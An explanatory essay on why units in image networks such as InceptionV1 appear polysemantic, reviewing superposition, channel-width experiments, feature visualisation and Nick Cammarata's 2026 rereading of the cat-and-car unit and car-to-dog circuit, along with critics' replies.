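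Together, the later units divide the layer's possible activity into a huge number of regions called polytopes. Within a region, no later unit switches on or off, so the rest of the network only multiplies and adds. The first unit's direction crosses regions with different meanings, so it is mixed overall but could have a single meaning within each region.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* tests this on a slightly different version of InceptionV1. When the researchers grouped similar patterns of activity in one branch of module 4c, most groups had a single meaning, such as one type of animal. This is weak evidence, because similar activity usually comes from similar images, whatever the units are doing. A more specific test found more boundaries, for a given distance, between patterns from images of different categories than between patterns from images of the same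 category. The difference was small, but it grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.

Other results favour ordinary directions. The same researchers used a standard method for finding the main directions in a layer's activity, and found directions that mostly kept one meaning across all the regions, even though the single units were highly polysemantic. They had also predicted that, as a pattern of activity was strengthened, the network's answer would change where boundaries are dense. But boundaries were densest at about half the normal strength, and many of the changes came at high strengths, where boundaries are sparse. The researchers were unsure whether the polytope view justifies its extra complexity.

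Regions explain how later layers handle a mixed unit, but not why it became mixed. The account works equally well with or without a shortage. When there is a shortage, the boundaries stop one feature from triggering the detectors for another.

### Telling these causes from a shortage

Each of these accounts implies something that a shortage of channels alone would not:

| Account | Observation that would support it over a shortage |
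|---|---|
| Turned axes | Single-meaning directions at right angles account for everything the layer carries |
| Cost of activity | Mixing changes when different strengths of the features occur together, with the same features and width |
| Chance at the start of training | Some units stay idle while others are mixed, and a new random start gives different pairs |
| Protection against noise | More dropout gives more mixing at the same width, and losing any one unit does little harm |
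| Regions | A direction changes meaning with its strength, in a layer with no more features than units |

Idle units are better evidence of accidental mixing than feature pairs that change between training runs, because a crowded layer could also pair its features differently after a new start. *Incidental polysemanticity* also suggests duplicating a mixed unit, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. If the mixing was an accident, each copy may take over one of the features. Nobody had tried this when the post appeared, and the copies might also split the features in a crowded layer, since duplicating a unit adds a channel.

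Most of these tests are easy in a toy model, where the experimenter chose the features, but hard in a network trained on photographs. Someone who finds right-angle directions for 200 features in a layer of 256 channels may have missed another 100 features. Bereska and Gavves list turned axes, noise and superposition as competing explanations and adopt superposition as a working hypothesis. As of Shi and colleagues' survey of September 2026, nobody had measured how much each contributes to the mixing in a trained network.

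## Experiments that change the width of a layer

If a shortage of channels causes mixing, training the same network with fewer channels should produce more of it. Researchers can test this cleanly in small models, where they choose the features. Experiments on networks trained with photographs are harder to interpret, because most changed something besides the width or measured something other than whether units have unrelated meanings.

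### Absolute values with too few units

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) repeated the absolute-value task that Elhage and colleagues used. The network receives six numbers and must output the absolute value of each. An exact solution takes two hidden units per input, or 12 for all six. Hamblin and colleagues trained four networks, with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden units, on inputs that were usually zero.

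They then turned on one input at a time, at +1 or −1, and measured how strongly it pushed each output up and down. A hidden unit with activity $h_k$ contributes $V_{jk}h_k$ to output $j$, where $V_{jk}$ is the weight between them. The upward and downward pushes on output $j$ are

$$E_j^+ = \sum_k \max(0,\; V_{jk}h_k), \qquad E_j^- = \sum_k \max(0,\; -V_{jk}h_k)$$

In the network with 12 hidden units, each input pushed only its own output. As the networks got narrower, inputs increasingly pushed other inputs' outputs up and down at once. For example, input 2 might activate two hidden units equally, and these might connect to output 5 with weights of 0.4 and −0.4. Output 5 is still correctly zero, but only because the two effects cancel. In all four networks, the upward push was larger than the downward push only at the correct output, so even the narrowest network performed the task well.

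The narrowest network must also have polysemantic units, at least if its hidden units have no biases. Without a bias, a hidden unit that responds to positive values of an input doesn't respond to negative values of it, so each input needs two units, one for each sign. Six inputs have 12 signs to cover, so each of the six hidden units has to respond to at least two inputs on average.

The task, the number of features and their rarity all stayed the same, so the shortage of units must have increased the interference. The experiment doesn't show how fast interference grows, because Hamblin and colleagues trained one network at each width and present the results as coloured grids without totals.

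They also show why this kind of interference is hard to recognise in a network whose features nobody chose. In a second task, the network had to report, for each of six pairs of inputs, whether exactly one input was on. With plenty of units, it can use an "or" unit that raises the output and an "and" unit that lowers it. When both inputs are on, the two effects cancel, which is the correct computation but looks just like two false signals cancelling.

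Hamblin and colleagues therefore looked for a different sign of sharing in InceptionV1. If a layer's features overlap, an image that contains one of them should disturb many units in the next layer at once. For 20 random units in each layer, they collected the images that pushed each unit hardest in either direction, then calculated the fraction of the collected images that were distinct. For example, if 20 units have 10 images each and 50 of the 200 are distinct, the score is 0.25. The score fell substantially in the deeper layers, while the images that activated each unit most remained nearly all distinct.

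InceptionV1's deeper modules have more channels than its early ones, so this apparent sharing increases as layers get wider. This fits the superposition account if deep features are rarer or far more numerous than early ones. But a few cluttered photographs that strongly activate everything in the previous layer would lower the score even without superposition.

### Bottlenecks in very small image networks

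Interference should matter most in networks with very few weights. Hollard and colleagues studied image networks with fewer than about 1.5 million weights, the kind that runs on phones and small sensors. They reasoned that finding superposition directly in such a network is nearly impossible, so they tried to suppress it and measured how much accuracy each design lost.

To suppress it they used an activation function called SoLU, which multiplies each channel by its share of the total activity at that position:

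$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If four channels have the values 4, 1, 1 and 1, SoLU returns about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four are 2, it returns 0.5 for each. It lets a single strong channel through and flattens activity that is spread over many channels, so a network that relies on faint overlapping signals should suffer. (A normalisation step follows, which rescales the result and may restore some of the faint signals.)

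Hollard and colleagues put several bottleneck designs into the same surrounding network and trained each with and without SoLU on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. All the designs use depthwise filters, which process one channel at a time, along with 1×1 filters that increase or reduce the number of channels. The designs differ in where the depthwise filters go:

- In the inverted bottleneck of MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, 1×1 filters first add channels, and the depthwise filters work on the enlarged set.
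- In the ConvNeXt design, the depthwise filters work on the block's input, before any channels are added.
- In MobileNeXt's "sandglass" design, they work at the two wide ends of the block, with a narrow layer in between.

The designs also differ in normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales each channel using its average and spread over many images, while layer normalisation rescales all the channels of one image together.

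| Design | Normalisation | Accuracy lost with SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck | batch | nearly 50% |
| Inverted bottleneck | layer | 17% |
| Sandglass | batch | 42% |
| Sandglass | layer | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | batch | 6% |
| ConvNeXt | layer | 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that depthwise filters should work on as many channels as the block receives, and that batch normalisation makes interference worse. The two sandglass rows are the most interesting for the shortage argument. Changing only the normalisation reduced the loss from 42% to 4%, so the number of channels cannot explain the difference.

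The loss in accuracy is a less certain measure of interference. SoLU penalises any code that spreads its signal over several channels, including one whose features are perfectly separate but lie at an angle to the channels. Hollard and colleagues also measured overlap more directly, by taking the dot product of two channels' activity after scaling each to length 1. A result of 0 means that the channels are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise and fall together. The two measures don't agree well. Channels were mostly close to unrelated in both MobileNetV3 and ConvNeXt, yet SoLU greatly reduced MobileNetV3's accuracy and barely affected ConvNeXt's. In MobileNeXt with batch normalisation, which also lost accuracy under SoLU, channels overlapped strongly in more than half of the layers.

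Overlap between channels is different from overlap between features. A channel for red and a channel for orange would overlap a lot, even though each has one meaning. A single channel for "red or vertical edge" has two meanings but could be unrelated to every other channel in the layer.

To test their conclusions, Hollard and colleagues designed the NoDepth Bottleneck, which keeps the depthwise filters at the width of the input, uses layer normalisation, and passes all the channels from the first expansion around the filters. They compared it with the MobileNet family on ImageNet. The older MobileNets do surprisingly well at small sizes. MobileNetV1 reaches 63.7% accuracy with 1.3 million weights, while MobileNetV2 reaches 60.3% with 1.7 million and MobileNetV3 reaches 58% with 1.6 million. The NoDepth network roughly matches MobileNetV1 at the smallest sizes, improves faster as it grows,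 and beats MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3. Hollard and colleagues show these gains only as curves, without giving figures.

The new design changes several things at once, so its success doesn't prove that less interference was the reason. MobileNeXt also fits that explanation poorly. It is one of the designs that depend most on what SoLU removes, yet it reaches 72% accuracy with 2.5 million weights, compared with 68.4% for a MobileNetV1 of about the same size. These experiments measured accuracy and activity but didn't check what any unit responds to.

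### Narrowing an early layer

The optic nerve, which carries the eye's output to the brain, has far fewer fibres than the eye has light-sensitive cells. In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey and colleagues (2019) imitated this bottleneck by training small convolutional networks with a narrow second layer on greyscale photographs.

A second layer as wide as the others learned filters for edges at particular angles, while a narrow one learned filters for light or dark spots, which respond to a change in brightness at any angle. With the narrow layer, filters for particular angles appeared in the next, wider layer. The network had too few channels in the narrow layer for all the orientations, and it learned a detector that didn't distinguish them rather than combining two unrelated orientations in one channel.

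A later filter that reads several positions can still work out the orientation from a single channel of spots. Three light spots one above another form a vertical line, and three side by side form a horizontal one.

Colour is different, since the middle of a red wall looks the same at every position. Harris and colleagues used the same kind of network on colour photographs, reducing the second layer from 32 channels to as few as one. They tested every unit with plain colours and grey gratings. As the layer became narrower, nearly all of its units became opponent to both, meaning some plain colours raised a unit's output and others lowered it, and likewise for gratings. In the layer after it, most units were opponent to neither. Narrow layers in deep networks also used a simpler colour code that set the image's red, green and blue channels against one another.

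Of all the experiments on trained networks, this one comes closest to showing that removing channels makes units respond to both colour and pattern. The effect was strongest in the narrow layer itself, as we would expect if a shortage of channels were the cause. But a spatially opponent unit need not be tuned to an orientation. A spot detector, for example, is spatially opponent because its output rises when a light stripe covers its centre and falls when a dark one does. Lindsey and colleagues' result suggests that many units in a narrow layer are like this, so they may combine colour with local contrast and be largely insensitive to the angle of a line.

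The test would also miss some either-or units. A unit whose output rises for red and for a vertical edge, and never falls below its baseline, is an either-or unit, but the test would classify it as non-opponent. The units after the bottleneck may therefore be less mixed than those inside it, or they may be mixed in a way that the test doesn't detect.

There is also a simpler explanation for the doubly opponent units. A layer with three or four channels that passes on most of a colour image has to carry brightness, colour and local contrast through each of them. If it does so nearly linearly, many different sets of filters would transmit the same information, so the mixture in any one unit would have no particular significance.

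### Widening networks and comparing large ones

An early experiment widened a layer instead of narrowing it. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, has 256 units. Researchers removed the layers above it, tripled its width to 768 units, and trained the network to recognise scenes. To label a unit, they compared the regions where it was most active with outlines that people had drawn around objects, parts, materials and colours. The wider network had about the same accuracy, but many more of its units matched a labelled concept, and together they matched a greater variety of concepts. Widening the layer to 1,024 and 2,048 units added little more variety.

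This result could fit the shortage argument, if the wider layer separated more concepts until it ran out of useful ones. However, tripling the number of units would increase the number of matches even if the fraction of good units stayed the same. The experiment also removed several layers, so width was not the only thing that changed. The labelling method gives each unit its best match, so a unit that responded to both red and vertical edges could count as a successful red detector.

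By the same method, four architectures rank in the order ResNet, VGG, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and AlexNet. Width alone can't explain this order, since VGG ranks ahead of GoogLeNet but has fewer channels in its last convolutional layer (512 compared with 1,024).

Later comparisons used human judges, who saw images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then picked which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine models, neither a larger network nor a larger training set made units easier to understand. None of the models did better than GoogLeNet, by then almost a decade old, and the most recent ones seemed to do worse. An automated version of the test has since covered more than 70 million units in 835 models. A layer's width and its position in the network both had some influence on the score, but in finished networks the two usually change together.

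These scores measure whether a unit's strongest responses are predictable, which isn't quite the same as whether the unit has one meaning. If the images that activate a unit most strongly are all red, participants will learn to pick the red image and do well, regardless of what else activates the unit more weakly.

The best-controlled changes of width in large networks come from research on why very wide networks don't overfit. Researchers trained image networks at between a quarter and four times their normal width. In one series, they changed the width of only one layer of Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1. Accuracy didn't fall as the networks grew. Depending on the network, the wider versions had more units that could be removed with almost no effect on the output, or more units whose activity was a weighted sum of other units' activity.

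So a network may not use extra channels to separate its features. Some of the redundant units could make a wide layer look more polysemantic than a narrow one. If a layer already has a unit for redness and a unit for vertical edges, a third unit that adds the two is both redundant and polysemantic. These experiments didn't measure what the units responded to, so it is unknown how many of the redundant units were polysemantic.

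### Retraining InceptionV1

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, the network where the question started. Almost none of the units in its last layer had seemed interpretable to the people who first studied it. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. In the new version, 99–100% of the last layer's units were easy to interpret, as was most of the rest of the network.

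If the network's size had caused the problem, the improved version should have had the same problem. Cammarata blames the old design, which made the later layers "overflow", and the weak tools people used to study them. Better tools explain only part of the improvement. They also make the original network considerably more legible, but the deep layers are still messy when he retrains the original architecture.

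The comparison holds model size fixed, but the shortage may still vary. Many modern designs have connections that let information bypass a layer, so the layer has less to carry. Such connections would relieve a shortage without adding channels. "Overflow" sounds rather like a shortage, though one caused by the design rather than the channel count.

Monosemantic units are also easy to get in the last layer, because even in the original network it had enough channels for each category to have its own. Finding them there shows that the polysemanticity in the original last layer was avoidable, but provides little evidence about the effect of a reduction to 16 channels in module 3a.

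Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Units in the smaller versions covered coarser concepts. For instance, a single unit responded to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate units for specific kinds. If the range refers to the number of weights and all layers grew in proportion, the number of channels per layer varied about 17-fold, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

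In the most severe test, Cammarata reduced module 3b of InceptionV1 from 480 channels to ten and retrained the network from scratch, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press report on Cammarata's essay. InceptionV1 has no connections around this module, so everything that reaches later layers must pass through those ten channels. The report describes all ten units as interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, and replaced ten separate detectors for curves at different angles. Two others responded to round shapes, which various more specialised units had previously detected.

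This is strong evidence that a shortage of channels need not produce arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence that a shortage doesn't cause sharing in general, because the ten curve detectors did end up sharing a unit. That unit has a simple name only because the detectors were so similar.

The result also fits the superposition account better than it might seem to. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond at only about 10% of positions, which is rare enough for sharing to be worthwhile in the toy models. But detectors for neighbouring angles often respond to the same curve, and Elhage and colleagues found that features which occur together can merge into one when space is short. The angles also form a natural cycle, like the days of the week in Ivanov and colleagues' example. And later layers can still recover the angle of a curve from where the "curve or ring" channel is active, as they could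 with a channel of spots in Lindsey and colleagues' networks. Merging angles is therefore one of the least harmful ways for a convolutional layer to save channels, and we would expect a network to do it before combining red and vertical edges.

With ten channels, the network may also have lost many features entirely. Its accuracy matters a great deal here, because a network that has lost most of its features has few left to mix.

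The results depend on how one judges whether a unit is legible. According to 高, Cammarata made images that activate a unit strongly, with settings that keep the optimisation close to the way real photographs activate it. He also looked at what suppresses the unit most, and sought a description that fits both what activates it and what suppresses it. The cat-and-car unit in the next section is an example. Cammarata acknowledges that scoring is difficult. He writes that similar figures for language models depend on how weak a response one counts and on what one regards as a single thing, and he treats any overall score as "a broad pointer".

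That matters more for narrow layers than for wide ones. As units become broader, so do the descriptions that fit them, and it gets harder to distinguish a coarse concept from a mixture that happens to have a name. A unit for "curves and rings" clearly represents one concept, but a unit for "warm colours and upright shapes" would be harder to classify, and an observer who expects coherent units might well accept it as coherent. The earlier tests with human participants avoid this problem because they score participants' predictions about new images rather than descriptions of units. They also found no improvement in recent architectures, which is hard to reconcile with figures near 100%. Running those tests on Cammarata's retrained networks would show whether the disagreement comes from the networks or from how they are judged.

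### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle whether a shortage of channels makes units that respond to colour or line orientation polysemantic. Researchers would train versions of one network, such as InceptionV1, that differ only in the number of channels in a single early layer. The reduction to 16 channels in module 3a is an obvious choice, since its branch mostly handles colour. They would give this layer, say, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 channels, and train each version from several random starts.

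Researchers would then measure every unit's response to plain colours, grey edges at many angles, and coloured edges, all at strengths that occur in photographs. To exclude faint preferences, they would count a unit as mixed only if plain colour and a grey edge each produced a sizeable response, perhaps a fifth of its response to the photographs that activate it most.

Parts of this experiment have already been done. Harris and colleagues used nearly the right images and changed the width of one layer, but their networks were small and their classification doesn't pick out either-or units. The Inception-v3 series changed one layer of a large network, but counted removable and redundant units. Cammarata's ten-channel network is the right kind of network and has a drastic change of width, but people judged its units by their descriptions.

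Even the complete experiment would need to control for accuracy. Narrow networks are usually less accurate, and units in a poorly trained network may be polysemantic for that reason alone. Researchers could check this by stopping the training of a wide network when it reaches the narrow network's accuracy, then comparing the units in the two networks.

Accidental mixing declines with width, as in the model from *Incidental polysemanticity*, so finding fewer mixed units in wider layers would not be enough to confirm the shortage argument. Researchers would also have to look for idle units.

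Training the same set of networks with half of the photographs turned grey could test the role of rarity. Colour would be present half as often, while the number of channels stayed the same. If the amount of mixing changed, channel count alone could not explain it. The superposition account predicts more sharing when colour is rarer. However, colour would also become less useful for the task, so a layer short of channels might drop it.

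## What pictures of units show, and how the best-known examples were reread

People usually judge whether a unit has one meaning or several by looking at photographs that activate it and at artificial images that a computer has adjusted until they activate it. InceptionV1's two most famous examples of polysemanticity came from pictures like these. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make both examples famous, wrote that he and his colleagues had misread them.

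### Photographs and optimised images

The photographs that activate a unit most strongly are real inputs, but each contains many things. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose top photographs show baseballs. The artificial image for the same unit shows stripes, so the stitching probably matters more than the ball.

Making such an artificial image is called feature visualisation. The computer starts with random noise and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise the unit's output. It adjusts all the pixels a little in the direction that helps, then repeats this many times. If $x$ is the image, $a_k(x)$ is the output of unit $k$ and $\eta$ is a small step size, each step is

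$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

Optimizing an image to activate a unit, without further constraints, usually produces fine-grained static that activates the unit strongly but doesn't resemble anything in a photograph. Researchers therefore shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at every optimization step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes can build up.

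Olah and colleagues treat an optimised image as evidence of what causes a unit to activate, because the optimisation adds something to the image only if it raises the unit's output. The photographs show what activates the unit in practice, and might reveal a second kind of trigger. Olah and colleagues consider the two together quite a strong argument.

They had much more evidence than this for their curve detectors. They tested those units on artificial curves, and rotated photographs to check that one detector stopped responding as the next became active. They traced how the weights build the detectors, and checked that later units that use them detect circles, spirals and other curved things. They also set the weights by hand and got a detector that behaved much like the original. The case for calling a unit polysemantic, by contrast, has usually rested on pictures alone.

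### Why one optimised image is not enough

Even a perfect optimisation can hide that a unit has two meanings. The added filter from earlier gives 4.5 for both plain red and a grey vertical edge. If the optimisation starts from an even mid-grey patch, it turns the left column dark red, the middle column bright red and the right column white, which gives 6, the filter's highest possible output. A different starting patch changes only how red the left column ends up, so the optimisation never produces plain red or the grey edge. Anyone who saw only this image would conclude that the filter detects a single feature, red things with a white right-hand border.

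*Feature Visualization* recommends making several images at once and penalising them for being alike. To compare images, the computer calculates a table $G$ for each one, which records how strongly every pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y)$$

It then maximises the unit's total output over all the images, minus a penalty for each pair of images, $p$ and $q$, with similar tables:

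$$\sum_p a_k(x_p) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{p<q} \cos\!\left(G^{(p)}, G^{(q)}\right)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and smaller if they differ. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to variety.

Suppose we make two images for the added filter. Two copies of the best image score $12 - \lambda$. A plain red image and a grey edge, with an assumed cosine of 0.2, score $9 - 0.2\lambda$, which is higher only when $\lambda$ is above 3.75. If the filter responded to the edge with 2 instead of 4.5, $\lambda$ would have to be above about 6.9. Revealing a weak second meaning therefore requires a strong penalty, but *Feature Visualization* warns that the pressure to be different can add unrelated details, such as eyes.

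A varied set of images can correct a wrong first impression of a unit. One unit seemed to detect the tops of dogs' heads, because a single image for it contained eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, but all of them showed fur. The photographs that activated the unit most included one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur.

### What the pictures can hide

The photographs that activate a unit most strongly may not show everything it responds to. For example, a unit might respond to 10,000 photographs of cats with an average of 8 and to 10,000 photographs of cars with an average of 6, with both sets of responses following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. A typical car would get three quarters of the response of a typical cat. But the top nine photographs would all score above about 12.7, and there is only about a 4% chance that any of the cars would score that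 high. Looking at photographs from the whole range of responses avoids this problem. Olah and colleagues did this when they checked that moderately active curve detectors were responding to less perfect curves.

Optimised images can exaggerate a unit's weak preferences. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on a channel for some shape and a weight of 0.1 on each of 20 channels for fur, eyes and snouts. In a photograph of a dog, the shape channel might be at 5 and the other 20 at 1 each, so the shape contributes 5 and the dog parts contribute 2. Optimisation can drive every channel much higher than any photograph does. With all 21 channels at 10, the shape contributes 10 and the dog parts contribute 20, so the image looks like a dog.

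This is more likely to happen with things common in the training data. InceptionV1 had to distinguish over a hundred breeds of dog, so many of its channels detect parts of dogs, and an optimisation that adds a little fur has many ways to add more. According to 高, Cammarata compares this to reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the score.

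Optimised images also call for caution more generally, because later experiments found that networks process them largely along different paths from natural images. Researchers have also shown that anyone who can modify a network can make its optimised images misleading, and that no one can guarantee the images are reliable without already knowing a lot about the network.

Someone looking at pictures of a unit has to decide whether the things in them are related. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that what these things have in common may become clear only once someone works out what the unit's output is used for.

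Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a language model that is active for text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely to come next. An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention John. A list of top images for a unit in an image network has the same limitation, because it shows which inputs activate the unit but not how the unit affects the output.

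### The cat-and-car unit as first described

Unit 55 of module 4e, usually written 4e:55, first became known in 2017 through *Feature Visualization*, which used it to show why it matters to generate varied images of a unit. The images showed cats, foxes and cars. In 2020 Olah and colleagues described the unit as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a polysemantic unit.

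They considered whether cats and cars share some property, but rejected this because the optimised images contained specific details, including a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and the shiny front of a car. If the unit responded only to a simple shape, whiskers would not raise its output, so the optimisation would not add them.

That is a good argument against the idea that a unit responds only to one simple shape. It is a weaker argument against the idea that a unit responds mainly to a shape and slightly to fur and faces, for the reason just described. To distinguish such a unit from a true either-or unit, researchers would need to measure how much each detail contributes to the unit's response in ordinary photographs.

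### The car detector and the dog units

The other famous example is about connections between units. A unit in module 4c detects cars, using positive weights for wheels at the bottom of a patch and windows at the top. Olah and colleagues found that this unit feeds into several units in module 4d that seem mostly to detect dogs, rather than into another car detector.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" concludes that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate". The network already had a separate signal for cars before mixing it with one for dogs, so the mixing can't be explained by the network detecting the two in closely related ways. The paper calls this superposition and proposes that it saves units. A later layer can still work out whether a car or a dog is present, as long as the two do not appear together.

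This is a way of storing cars only if some later unit recovers them. Suppose three units in module 4d each respond to cars and to a different breed of dog. A car makes all three output 1, and a dog makes only one of them do so. A later unit that adds the three outputs, subtracts 2 and sets negative results to 0 would then output 1 for a car and 0 for a dog. Without such a unit, the connections from the car unit to the dog units could have many other purposes.

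Olah and colleagues published only this one circuit. Cammarata writes that it was the only one he ever saw, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another with the right shape. One circuit is very little evidence for a phenomenon that led much of the field to stop studying single units, though the toy models that Elhage and colleagues trained two years later do not depend on this circuit.

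### V shapes instead of cats and cars

Cammarata's essay describes 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. According to 高, he used the same two kinds of picture as in his other work on the network: images that activate the unit naturally and images that suppress it. The constraints that keep the activating images natural also remove much of the stray fur.

Foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame, the pointed fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat all activate the unit. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. The flames and the fireboat are the most useful examples, because they contain no cats or cars and nobody would have predicted them from the 2020 description. The foxes are less surprising, since they were already among the varied images in 2017.

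InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to every unit, which turns negative values into zero. Optimisation can search for images that suppress a unit by making its weighted sum $z$ as negative as possible, but the next module receives the same zero for a football as for an empty sky. Round shapes affect the unit's output only when something in the same patch would otherwise activate it. The suppressing images therefore show how the weights are arranged and help to narrow down a description of the unit, but its output does not indicate roundness to later layers.

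The evidence for V shapes, as 高 describes it, still consists of pictures, though better ones. The constraints that remove stray fur from these pictures were chosen to give a clean image, and they could remove fur even if the unit has a modest preference for it. The V shape also doesn't obviously account for the cat legs, because two legs that meet at the top form an upside-down V, and 高's list of triggers includes nothing like that.

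V shapes are probably part of what 4e:55 responds to, because they explain cases that the old description missed. It is less clear whether they are all it responds to. A unit that responds only to V shapes, and more strongly to furry or shiny ones, would fit every observation so far except perhaps the legs.

### Front views instead of dogs

Cammarata says that nothing reads the combination of dog units that was supposed to store the car. 高 reports that automated agents traced how signals flow through the circuit and cut connections to see what changed. On this account, the supposed dog units detect whether an object is symmetrical and directly faces the camera. Their optimised images all showed dogs because dogs are so common in the training data that the optimisation gets stuck on them. These units send signals to both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs.

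This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the V shape because it comes from interventions as well as pictures. It also fits the separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads that Olah and colleagues described in 2020. A network that already represents which way a dog is facing might well have units for things that face straight ahead.

Simple photographs could test the new description against the old one:

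| Photograph | Dog unit that also carries a car signal | Front-view unit |
|---|---|---|
| Dog from the front | responds | responds |
| Dog from the side | responds | silent |
| Car from the front | responds | responds |
| Car from the side | responds | silent |
| Owl from the front | silent | responds |

The owl is probably the best test. A unit for dogs' faces would also ignore a dog seen from the side, but it should respond only weakly to an owl.

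Later modules receive information about the photograph only through the outputs of module 4d. If none of its units is a plain car detector, the information that a car is present must be spread over several of them. Under superposition, a later layer recovers that information from units that each respond to unrelated things. Under Cammarata's account, it would combine units that each represent something relevant, such as "faces the camera" and perhaps "has wheels". The two accounts differ in whether each unit's response makes sense by itself.

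The car unit is also an odd source for a front-view signal, because it relies on wheels, which are easiest to see from the side. One possible explanation is that the unit responds well enough to cars from every angle. Measuring how active it is for cars seen head-on would help test this.

### How a unit could grow into unrelated things

A shared shape or pose can't explain every unit that seems mixed. For most of the rest, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalisation", in which a unit that detects one thing comes to respond, during training, to something related, and then to something related to that. He describes a language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

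高 gives a visual example. A unit begins by detecting yellow rapeseed flowers. Its response spreads to other yellow things, round things, and animals that appear in flower fields, including dogs. Eventually it responds to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

If cats and cars both activate a unit because they are V-shaped, one description covers everything that activates it. At the end of a growth process, there may be no such description. "iy" and "do it yourself" have nothing in common as text, yet either is enough to activate the neuron. A unit like this could still be polysemantic by the usual definition, but a shared history would connect its meanings.

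Such connections are easy to invent afterwards. Given enough steps, one can get from almost anything to almost anything else, so the fact that a viewer can find a path from rapeseed to broccoli means little. Two further observations would make the explanation much stronger:

- The steps in between should also activate the unit. A unit that responds to rapeseed and broccoli but ignores other yellow or round things did not get there by this path, unless it later lost those responses.
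- Copies of the network saved during training should show the responses appearing in the right order.

The second of these is feasible, and Cammarata says the idea that units grow during training has held up everywhere he has looked. He suggested it in a 2021 paper on multimodal neurons, before he had watched any neurons grow. When he retrains InceptionV1 with its original design and follows the least interpretable units he can find, they expand to cover features he considers reasonable and adjacent.

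Recursive generalisation and superposition also make different predictions about which features share a unit. In the toy models of superposition, features that rarely occur together are best suited to sharing a unit. Under recursive generalisation, a unit extends its response to related features, so it should respond to things that resemble each other or appear in the same scenes, like flowers and dogs in fields. Researchers could test this by measuring how often a mixed unit's triggers appear together. Most pairs of objects rarely share a patch of a photograph, so the test would need to check whether the triggers occur together more often than chance.

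The growth account describes which things end up on the same unit, but a shortage of channels may still affect how broad a range each unit covers. Cammarata himself reports that units in smaller networks cover coarser concepts.

### The replies to the essay

The essay attracted a lot of attention. 高 reports that roon, an OpenAI researcher, called it an important moment in the history of science. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, also gives the views of three critics:

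- Chris Potts of Stanford University dismissed the essay as hardly more than a hunch, and said that the underlying problems are as hard as before.
- Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' workings that anyone understands at less than 0.01%. He wrote that the essay leaves the public with an unrealistic idea of the field.
- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting, but said that it does little to change the overall picture of interpretability.

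None of these critics claims that 4e:55 detects something other than V shapes, or that the dog units really are dog units. Hilton's objection is about the largest modern models, and his figure could be right even if Cammarata has explained every unit in InceptionV1. Nanda's is about how much the essay should change people's views of a whole field. Potts's could apply to the image examples, and the essay more or less concedes it by calling itself an informal "working hypothesis". But a hunch about two particular units is fairly easy to check.

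Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. That question is central to the dispute over the car circuit, which is about whether later units read a combination of neurons.

Most of the argument since then has been about language models. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata studied each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, calling them its poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, and that he and his colleagues cannot yet explain 2–4%. Using earlier methods, a project he had started at OpenAI found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

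Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, followed with measurements on a larger Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in the model's expert layers, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons have a single role, or one that matters far more than any other. But they call some neurons "genuinely polysemantic", a more moderate claim than the essay's title suggests.

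inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the first of these measurements to 23 models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons at each step, but the number they need goes up. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Someone who wants to follow a single prediction therefore has more to read in a larger model, even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

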